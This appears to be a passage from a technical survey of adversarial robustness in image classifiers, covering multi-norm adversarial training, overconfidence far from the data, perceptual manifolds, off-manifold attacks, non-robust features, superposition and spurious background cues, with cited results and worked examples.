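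### Training against several families at once

Tramèr and Boneh's results show that adding a family to training usually protects against that family. Protecting against unseen families this way is harder. Kang and colleagues trained networks on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together, which took twice the computation of $\ell_2$ training and raised the average score on the six benchmark attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Training on $\ell_\infty$ and elastic attacks together never protected against elastic attacks as well as training on elastic attacks alone.

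Training against more families takes more computation because each family needs its own search. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used 10 attack steps for $\ell_\infty$ and 20 for $\ell_1$, since 10 were too few for a strong $\ell_1$ attack. If each step takes about as much computation as a weight update, training on one batch takes 11 units of computation for $\ell_\infty$ alone and 31 for both families. A single search over all the families could take less, but Tramèr and Boneh expect this to be difficult for sets that barely overlap, such as $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ balls.

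Data may be another limit. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against both families and got 100% accuracy on the training images but only about 60% on test images under attack. They suggest that the networks memorised examples because the training failed to find features that resist both families.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the conflict by training separate copies of a network on unaltered images, $\ell_\infty$ attacks and $\ell_2$ attacks. A shared network keeps a running average of their weights, and after an initial period the copies periodically restart from that average. Each copy can use its own learning rate and optimiser, and no single update has to balance all three tasks. Wang and colleagues report better robustness to both norms than earlier methods, along with better accuracy on unaltered images. The method still runs a separate attack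 for each norm, and it updates three sets of weights instead of the single set used in joint training.

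## How do adversarially trained networks respond far from the data?

Most of the attacks in the previous section start from a real image and leave its subject recognisable. A network also has to label inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as random noise, and it often does so with high confidence. One reason is the network's architecture, which adversarial training doesn't change.

### Confidence along a ray

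A classifier with $K$ classes converts its scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

A classifier's confidence is the largest of the probabilities it assigns to the classes. Ideally, confidence would be low on inputs far from the training data. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost every input $x$, a ReLU network's confidence on $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as the factor $\alpha$ grows.

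The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back, so a ray from the origin passes through each region at most once and eventually stays in one of them. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. The gap between the score with the largest slope and every other score therefore keeps growing, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1.

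For a two-class example, suppose the lead of class A over class B along some ray is

$$g(\alpha) = \alpha - 1.5 \max(0, \, \alpha - 2)$$

The probability of A is then $1/(1 + e^{-g(\alpha)})$.

| $\alpha$ | Lead of A over B | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | A | 88% |
| 6 | 0 | tie | 50% |
| 10 | −2 | B | 88% |
| 20 | −7 | B | 99.9% |

Adversarial training around $\alpha = 1$ doesn't determine the coefficient 1.5 if its perturbations stay below the bend at $\alpha = 2$. With a coefficient of 0, the network's confidence would approach 100% for A instead of B. The confidence doesn't approach 100% only if the coefficient is exactly 1, which the theorem excludes by assuming that no two classes have identical slopes in any region.

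The theorem covers adversarially trained ReLU networks too, because it depends only on the form of the function the network computes. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond less the further an input is from the training points, instead give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data.

Image pixel values are bounded, so $\alpha$ can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on valid images of smoothed noise, using networks without ordinary adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on the noise, compared with 94.9% on real test images. When PGD changed the noise by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the confidence, the average reached 100.0%. An MNIST network had a lower average confidence on the unaltered noise, at 46.3%, but it also reached 100.0% under PGD.

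They also tested the ray construction by multiplying uniform noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for MNIST. After they clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values, the CIFAR-10 network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to 1, so these images are mostly white. Even networks trained to be unsure about noise eventually became confident along these rays, though the CIFAR-10 network needed a median factor of 45.3.

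### Perceptual manifolds

To find out how much of image space a network confidently assigns to each class, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p_c(x) > 0.9\}$$

This is the set of all valid images that the network assigns to $c$ with more than 90% confidence. For CIFAR-10, $D$ is 3,072.

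They sample the set by starting from uniform random noise and following the gradient that raises $\log p_c(x)$. After each step, they clip the pixels to valid values, and they stop once the confidence exceeds 0.9. Repeating this up to a million times gives a cloud of images, whose spread they summarise with the participation ratio:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

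Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along one principal direction. If the images vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. If one direction has variance 9, another has variance 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, not the manifold's dimension in the strict sense. If a network's outputs are continuous, any nonempty perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the confidence above 0.9.

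Salvatore and colleagues compared an ordinary network with 17 others from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks under AutoAttack. The figures below are for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Network's robust accuracy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | – | about 10 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | 0% | about 3,060 |
| Samples from a network trained by Wong and colleagues | 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
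| Samples from the most robust networks, averaged over classes | highest of the 18 | about 250 |

The network trained by Wong and colleagues withstands AutoAttack on 43% of test images, yet the images it classifies as frogs with high confidence are spread over nearly as many directions as they are for a network with no robustness. Adversarial training can therefore make a network much more robust near the data while hardly narrowing the range of distant inputs it classifies confidently.

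The most robust networks have much narrower sets, but a ratio of 250 is still far above 10. Volume grows exponentially with dimension, so the volumes differ far more than the ratios do. With ten distinguishable steps in each direction, 10 directions give $10^{10}$ images and 250 give $10^{250}$. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment between machine and human perception.

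A second measure, which estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, gives the same order. The estimates are about 20 for photographs, about 150 for the most robust networks and at least 500 for the ordinary one. The estimates for networks are lower bounds, because the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

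Most of the sampled images look like noise to people, except some from the narrowest sets of the most robust networks. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable (ratios of 140, 133 and 80). A network with 60.04% robust accuracy produced recognisable dogs and horses at ratios of about 300. Gradient ascent found these images starting from pure noise, so the response of such networks far from the data is at least partly meaningful.

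Even for the most robust networks, the directions in which the samples varied most matched those of real photographs barely better than chance. But the samples did become smoother as robustness increased. Samples from ordinary networks had equal power at all frequencies, like white noise, while those from robust networks had more power at low frequencies, as photographs do.

The same method gives similar results on larger images. For a standard ImageNet network, at a confidence threshold of 0.8, the ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, also gave ratios above 135,000, and the ratio for a prompt of random letters was no lower than for "a photo of a bedroom". The sampled images for CLIP had to match the text with a similarity of at least 0.6. Real photographs usually score about 0.3 against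 short prompts, so this threshold excludes typical photographs of the thing described.

### Why the correlation does not prove a cause

Across the 18 networks, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples occur because the sets are so broad. If the "cat" set fills nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

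They make this argument precisely with a toy model. The set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a typical radius $R$, placed at random in the space of images. The average squared distance from a random image to it is roughly

$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left(0, \, \sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2$$

In their simulation, this squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The model explains the direction of the trend but not the size of adversarial perturbations, since a squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7 and the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows at most 1.74. The formula also suggests that narrowing the sets further would have little effect. When $R$ is large enough for the second term to vanish, reducing $d$ from 250 to 10 raises the squared distance only from 470 to 510.

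In real networks, gradient ascent did travel further to reach the narrower sets. The squared distance was about 600 for the narrowest and close to zero for the broadest. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern, at least for the "truck" class used in that test.

The sampling method probably produces part of this relationship. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's samples. Those samples barely differ from their starting noise because gradient ascent stops after a very short distance. When samples have to move farther, they have more opportunity to converge on shared patterns, which lowers the ratio. The broad spread is therefore good evidence that almost any noise image has a confident "frog" nearby, but it depends on the distance it is supposed to explain.

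The 90% threshold is also a problem because a robust network's perceptual manifold then leaves out many photographs that the network classifies correctly. Robust networks usually have only 60–70% confidence on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often have at least 95%. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant changes its confidence, and hence its perceptual manifold, without changing its labels or its true robustness. Some of the correlation may simply reflect the lower confidence of more robust networks.

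The networks also differ in architecture, training data and loss, any of which could affect both robustness and the breadth of the perceptual manifolds. None had been trained to narrow its manifolds, so the comparison does not test whether changing their breadth changes robustness. Salvatore and colleagues excluded networks with gradient masking, sometimes added noise or momentum to the search on the more robust networks, and failed to sample one class in each of two networks. These differences make the comparison less uniform, but they seem unlikely to account for a fall from 3,060 to 250.

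### Small steps off the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found that close to the data, adversarially trained networks respond less to small random steps off the data manifold than to steps along it.

Their definition compares two averages. Let $u$ be random noise added to an image $x$, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of it perpendicular to the manifold at $x$. An output $f$ is $\rho$-off-manifold robust if

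$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\right]} \le \rho$$

For very small normally distributed noise, the change in output is the gradient multiplied by the step, so the left-hand side becomes

$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

This is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. When this share is low, the network's gradients lie mostly along the manifold, in directions that turn one plausible image into another. Srinivas and colleagues use this to explain perceptually aligned gradients, the long-standing observation that robust networks' gradients look like meaningful parts of the image when displayed as pictures. It would also help explain why strong attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce changes that people recognise.

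To test the idea on CIFAR-10, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. Changing those numbers slightly gives 128 directions along the estimated manifold at each image. They then moved images by random steps of a fixed length, either along these directions or perpendicular to them, and measured the change in each classifier's outputs. The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks trained at many strengths with several methods, including PGD training against $\ell_2$ attacks.

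As the strength increased, the networks passed through three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate but more sensitive to steps off the manifold than along it.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Sensitivity off the manifold has fallen below sensitivity along it, which has hardly changed. The network is still accurate.
- **Excessive robustness.** Sensitivity along the manifold falls too, and accuracy drops steeply with it.

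The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for a given data distribution. Networks in this regime also had the most meaningful gradients. Srinivas and colleagues compared each network's gradient with the direction in which a separate image-generating model would make the image more probable. The two looked more alike as adversarial training got stronger, up to an intermediate strength, and less alike beyond it.

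Their explanation is that robustness costs less off the manifold. A penalty on the squared gradient, for instance, splits into two parts:

$$\lambda \|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda \|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

Real images differ in the on-manifold directions, so lowering the on-manifold part makes it harder to tell the classes apart. Training therefore lowers the off-manifold part first, since this doesn't interfere with classification. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this for deep networks.

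They also tested robustness to irrelevant content by placing the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

The result for weakly trained networks gives the dimpled manifold model some of the support it lacked. Ordinary networks were more sensitive off the manifold even to random steps of equal length, which, unlike the attacks that Shamir and colleagues compared, don't benefit from the larger number of perpendicular directions.

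For the same reason, the result for robust networks doesn't mean that an attacker should stay on the manifold. Suppose the squared sensitivity in each off-manifold direction is a quarter of that in each on-manifold direction. With 2,944 off-manifold directions and 128 on-manifold ones, the off-manifold part of the gradient is still about 2.4 times as long as the on-manifold part. An attacker can combine the effects of all the off-manifold directions in a single step, whereas in a random step they mostly cancel. In this example $\rho$ is 0.85, compared with 0.96 if the network were equally sensitive in every direction.

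Another reason for caution is that the manifold is estimated by compressing each CIFAR-10 image to 128 numbers, which loses much of its fine detail. Many "off-manifold" steps therefore probably consist of high-frequency noise. Yin and colleagues had already found that adversarial training makes networks much less sensitive to such noise, so part of the new result may be the same effect measured differently.

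### How both findings can hold

Low sensitivity near the data and high confidence far away are compatible, because the two measurements concern different distances. The toy function from the first section has both properties:

$$f(x) = x_1 - 5 \max(0, \, |x_2| - 0.1)$$

Near the training point $(1, 0)$, vertical steps off the manifold do not change the score, so $\rho = 0$ for small enough noise. But at $(1, 2.1)$ the score is −9, or 99.99% confidence in the negative class. The bend cannot be detected by measuring the slope at the training point.

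The distances in image space differ just as much. An allowed CIFAR-10 perturbation is at most 1.74 long, while two random noise images are typically about 22.6 apart. Adversarial training acts directly at the shorter distance and indirectly at the longer one, through the weights, which the network uses for every input. The indirect effect was small for the frog class in the network trained by Wong and colleagues, but the recognisable horses and deer show that it can be substantial in the strongest networks.

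### Do adversarial examples leave the manifold?

All of this assumes that the distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold inputs is useful for explaining adversarial examples. Researchers disagree about that, partly because nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, a problem that synthetic data avoid.

Stutz and colleagues found that attacks on a synthetic alphabet left the manifold nearly at right angles. They obtained a similar result on real handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image with its 50 nearest neighbours. They also attacked along the manifold by changing the hidden variables that generate a letter, such as its rotation and shear, searching for settings that made the classifier fail.

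They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more data, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded almost as often as before. This is good evidence that the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses. Training on more letters improves how a network handles letters, but not how it handles the noise patterns that lie between them and the rest of image space.

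Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a data set called SineNet. Each image is a 60 × 60 drawing of a random curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A set of 1,200 numbers determines each curve, so the manifold is known exactly and a program can compute the correct label for any point on it. Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million different drawings, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly.

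An attack on the 1,200 numbers had little effect. Kindermans and Staats tried nine attack sizes, recomputing the correct label after each attack, and accuracy never fell below 94.8%. An attack that made a very hard-to-see change to the pixels, with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.15, reduced accuracy to 12.86%.

Of the ordinary test errors, 53% were extremely close to the point where the correct label changes, compared with 6% of all images. On-manifold attacks also tended to succeed on difficult drawings, such as curves that nearly touch. But the pixel attack worked on easy and difficult drawings alike, so a network could miss an obvious crossing.

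Kindermans and Staats next trained a network on drawings with random noise added to every pixel, and accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They describe the noise as inflating the manifold so that it contains the attacked images, though one could equally say that they trained the network off the original manifold. Giving the network correct labels in the surrounding region removed about 92% of the errors.

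This seems to contradict the early MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which training on random noise barely helped. The size of the noise explains much of the difference. In the SineNet experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel, so it typically moved an image by 0.08 along any given direction, more than half the length of the attack. On MNIST, the noise and the attack had the same limit per pixel, so the noise typically moved an image at most about 1/28 as far in the attack's direction as the attack did.

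The defence became somewhat weaker with more pixels. At 120 × 120 pixels, an attack of the same strength per pixel is twice as long (0.30), and accuracy under this attack was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise training to work as well on photographs, which have more pixels, fewer training examples and less reliable labels.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, which uses real images, reports instead that on-manifold attacks do more damage than ordinary ones and that adversarial training does not account for them. Its main attack uses a generative model to convert an image into a short code, changes the code to mislead the classifier and generates a new image from the changed code. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

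| Training | Unaltered images | PGD on pixels | PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| PGD on pixels | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| PGD on the code | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

The fall from 50.18% to 8.51% shows that adversarial training on pixels gave little protection against the generated images. The result is weaker evidence about the manifold, because the attack limits how much the code changes but not how much the pixels change. The new image can therefore be far outside the training family, and the network may be failing for the same reason it fails on rotated photographs. The generator is also imperfect, so some of its images may not be plausible photographs, and nobody recomputed their correct labels, as Kindermans and Staats could for theirs.

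A second experiment keeps the perturbations small and restricts an ordinary $\ell_2$ attack to certain directions. The attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12% when confined to the 500 directions in which the data vary most, to 22% when confined to the 500 in which they vary least, and to 5.27% when unrestricted. High-variance directions are therefore useful to an attacker, although moving a photograph along one of them doesn't necessarily produce another realistic photograph.

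The figures for an adversarially trained network are harder to interpret. Attacks confined to 1,000 directions reduced its accuracy to 58.74% and 66.43%, but the paper reports 73.22% under an unrestricted attack. An unrestricted attack can use any perturbation that a restricted one can, so either the unrestricted search was weaker or the settings differed.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason why adversarial training might have little effect along the manifold. It models each class as a Gaussian and shows that an attacker gains most in the directions where the data vary least. Adversarial training therefore overestimates the variance in those directions. For one attack strength, the fitted variance rises by 87% in a low-variance direction but by only 2% in a direction where the true variance is fifty times as large. This result is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' view that ordinary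 attacks mostly leave the manifold, although the paper emphasises attacks that stay on it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which changes count as on-manifold and how large they may be. Small attacks usually leave a known manifold when they are allowed to, and on SineNet, with enough data, attacks restricted to the manifold rarely succeeded. Larger changes that keep an image roughly natural can still fool an adversarially trained network. Adding these changes to training helps, as it does with the norm-bounded families. The network trained on both attacks gained 20 points against changes to the code and lost less than half a point against PGD on pixels.

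## How are the spurious features identified?

Like "off-manifold", "spurious" is ambiguous. Researchers use it for three kinds of pattern, which respond differently to an attack and to a change in the data.

One kind is the non-robust feature, the name that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give to a predictive pattern that a small perturbation can reverse. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature $\phi$ is a number computed from the image. Its usefulness is the average of $y\,\phi(x)$, and its usefulness under attack is

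$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; y\,\phi(x + \delta)\right]$$

Suppose a fine texture has the value $0.02y$ in every image, while the background has the value $y$ in 95% of training images and $-y$ in the rest. The attacker may change each value by 0.03. The table gives the usefulness of both features.

| Feature | Training images | Training images under attack | New images with unrelated backgrounds |
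|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The texture is a non-robust feature, which predicts the label on natural images and fails only under attack. The background remains predictive under attack but fails when the data change. The training attack creates other patterns, which do not occur in natural images. One example is the label information that Kurakin and colleagues found in FGSM perturbations, which predicts the label in training but disappears when the attacker uses a different method.

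### Are adversarial examples bugs or features?

Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks work by adding and removing non-robust features. In one experiment, they built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog with PGD until an ordinary network labelled it "cat", then gave it the label "cat". They trained a new network only on such images and tested it on ordinary photographs.

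*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. With random target labels, the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class received the label of the next class in the list, so a network that learned from the visible objects would get almost every photograph wrong. Accuracy was still 33.4%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

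Preetum Nakkiran objected in 2019 that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. Nakkiran's attack fools one network, $f_0$, while a group of identically trained networks keeps giving the original label. It searches for an image $x'$ that lowers

$$L(f_0(x'), \, y_{\text{target}}) + L(\bar{f}(x'), \, y)$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the group's average output. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on such images, accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. They call these examples adversarial bugs, because they exploit a blind spot of one particular network.

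Since both kinds exist, Crawford and colleagues measured how common each is. For every attacked network, they trained four more with different random seeds and calculated how much the attack changed the average output of those four. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack changed the other networks' average output about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 indicates a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

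| Attack budget | Ordinary network: accuracy | Ordinary network: share below 0.10 | Adversarially trained: accuracy | Adversarially trained: share below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Weak attacks mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly change features that all the networks use. Adversarial training raised the average change per pixel needed to manipulate these shared features from 0.013 (about 3/255) to 0.051 (about 13/255).

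Some of the remaining failures of adversarially trained networks may be arbitrary. At 8/255, more than a third of the successful attacks hardly affected four networks that differed only in their random seeds. Underspecification predicts this kind of variation between runs. The other failures were at least partly shared. These figures may overstate the share of bugs, because some images were probably so close to the decision boundary before the attack that a tiny change in every network's output could flip one network's label.

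A different test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues altered both kinds of adversarial example with the same random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes they had used on the training images. Of the ordinary adversarial examples, 95.1% kept the attacker's label. Of the examples built to fool only one network, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the perturbation needed to manipulate the shared features stayed at 0.013.

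### Can a data set contain only robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features. They adjusted each image until its internal representation in an adversarially trained network matched that of a chosen target image, then gave it the target's label. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained normally on this set had 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained normally on the original images. At 8/255, the network trained on the new set had 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

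*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the original account of both robust and non-robust features. According to Crawford and colleagues, it takes this gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. It also asks whether non-robust features are useful in a stronger sense. If they are, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

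Crawford and colleagues instead attribute the gap to non-robust features that the new network learned from a data set meant to exclude them. If the network were using only robust features, most successful attacks on it should be bugs. But at 8/255 only 9.6% scored below 0.10, so most of the attacks manipulated features that similarly trained networks shared. The features a data set contains therefore depend partly on the network that learns from it, and nobody can list them from the images alone.

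Non-robust features may also be more recognizable to people than noise-like perturbations suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On this view, an attacker exploits a fragile detector of a real difference between the classes.

### Features that share directions

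*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) looks for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. A layer with 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent many more features if few of them are active at once, because their directions can then overlap without interfering much. This is called superposition.

An attacker can make the interference between features add up. Suppose a layer spreads 100 features evenly over 20 dimensions, each with a direction of length 1. A typical pair then overlaps by about 0.2, positively or negatively. If the attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.1, choosing the signs so that the effects add up, the readout of a target feature shifts by about 99 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2. The whole change has a length of about 1, and a change of that length to the target feature alone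 would shift its readout by only 1.

Gorton and Lewis tested this by training 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, using data with different numbers of active features. Networks trained on sparser features had more superposition and were more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Sparsity changes the data as well as the network, so this comparison alone could be misleading. But adversarial training also reduced superposition when the data stayed the same. In one pair of networks, the adversarially trained one had about half the average interference of the other.

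The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because nobody can measure its superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The more robust a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet was, the lower the reconstruction error at a given number of features. Gorton and Lewis know of no explanation other than reduced superposition. But adversarially trained networks may also discard fine detail, as the results of Yin and colleagues suggest. Their activity would then vary in fewer directions and be easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap.

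They also counted active features in the last stage of the network. PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128. A plotting error in an early version of the paper exaggerated these differences in a figure, but the authors corrected it. The PGD count is consistent with an attack that works through many features at once, but it could also reflect the difficulty of describing unusual activity with a dictionary of features learned from natural images.

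Superposition offers a middle position in the dispute. A perturbation that activates many useful features through their overlaps can look like noise, and a new network can still learn something about the target class from it. Gorton and Lewis don't claim that superposition is the only cause of adversarial examples, and their method doesn't identify which features in a photograph an attack exploits.

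### Backgrounds and other known cues

Spurious cues are easier to test for when researchers already know about them. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) examines whether adversarial training makes networks rely more on cues such as backgrounds, which often correlate with the label but do not determine it.

They start with a linear model in which a number $Y$ depends only on some "core" inputs, plus noise. The other inputs are correlated with the core ones but add no information about $Y$ once the core inputs are known. A predictor with weights $\theta$ minimises its average squared error under attack, which is

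$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(|Y - \theta \cdot X| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2\right] = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \epsilon \|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical error on unaltered data and $\|\theta\|_q$ is the dual of the attacker's norm, as in the earlier comparison of perturbation families. The equality holds for normally distributed data, with $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. Using the other inputs can only raise $\sigma_\theta$, so ordinary training gives them no weight. Adversarial training may give them some, because spreading the weights over more inputs can lower $\|\theta\|_q$.

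Suppose a spurious input equals a core input throughout the training data. On that data, a weight of 1 on the core input gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each. The table shows how far an attacker can shift the prediction per unit of budget. In its last row, the spurious input is three times as large as the core one, so a weight of 1/3 on the spurious input alone gives the same predictions.

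| Predictor | $\ell_1$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core input only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weight on both inputs | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Spurious input only, at three times the scale | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker has to divide the budget between the two inputs, so using both makes the predictor more robust. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every input by the full amount, so spreading the weights brings no benefit unless the spurious input has a larger scale, which makes it harder to disturb. In a simulation with two core inputs and three spurious ones, Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that reliance on the spurious inputs grew with the budget for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, but for $\ell_\infty$ only when they increased the scale of those inputs.

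The training objective produces this reliance. Retraining with a new random seed would not remove it, since the loss is convex in the weights. In this it differs from the leftover initial weights in the example with 900 unused inputs, though both can cause errors on data unlike the training set.

To see whether the effect occurs in real networks, Moayeri and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They used two norms and five budgets for each design, which gives twenty adversarially trained networks, along with ordinary ones for comparison. Five benchmarks measured reliance on context:

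- **ImageNet-9** puts objects on new backgrounds, taken either from images of the same class or from random images. The drop in accuracy between the two was larger than in the ordinary network for nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones.
- **Waterbirds** combines land birds and water birds with matching or mismatched backgrounds. Mismatched backgrounds did more damage than in the ordinary network for all ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones.
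- **RIVAL10** and **Salient ImageNet-1M** compare the damage from noise on the important part of an image with the damage from noise elsewhere. Training with $\ell_2$ attacks made the important part matter relatively less on both. Training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks did so only on RIVAL10.
- **ObjectNet** shows household objects in unusual places and positions. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. They showed no such extra loss under noise and blur, which leave the background's relation to the label intact.

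The stronger effect for $\ell_2$ training agrees with the linear model. To explain the mixed $\ell_\infty$ results, Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are effectively on a smaller scale when a network has to separate 1,000 classes, because a smaller change makes one background look typical of another class. They did not measure this scale. The theory also doesn't explain why, in a further set of wider networks, some $\ell_\infty$-trained networks relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did.

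The adversarially trained network's lower accuracy complicates the comparison. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 75.80% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the one trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget classified 56.13% correctly. Random backgrounds reduced ImageNet-9 accuracy by a relative 18.9% in the adversarially trained network and 9.7% in the ordinary one. A weak classifier may rely on context because it recognises objects poorly, whether or not adversarial training caused the weakness. Ordinary networks with equally low accuracy would be a useful control. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint as well as the background.

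Moayeri and colleagues then tested whether a spurious cue can make a network more robust. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually redder and the other five usually greener, and used ordinary training. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the network did under attack on test images tinted the same way. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain without an attack. If the test set shares a spurious cue, a network can therefore get a higher robustness score by learning that cue, even though the cue will fail elsewhere.

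This approach requires someone to name the cue and separate it from the object. The linear model also assumes that the core and spurious inputs are separate. But Moayeri and colleagues point out that an object's colour, for example, may be a spurious feature mixed in with the core ones.

### Inserting a feature

Nobody knows the complete list of cues in a natural data set, but researchers can add one of their own. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used this method to study catastrophic overfitting. They added a pattern $v(y)$ for each label to every CIFAR-10 image:

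$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta \, v(y)$$

Each pattern consists of broad bands of +1 and −1, so it changes every pixel value by exactly $\beta$. A network can use the pattern alone, without the photograph. The question is whether it also needs the photograph once an attacker can change each pixel by $\epsilon$.

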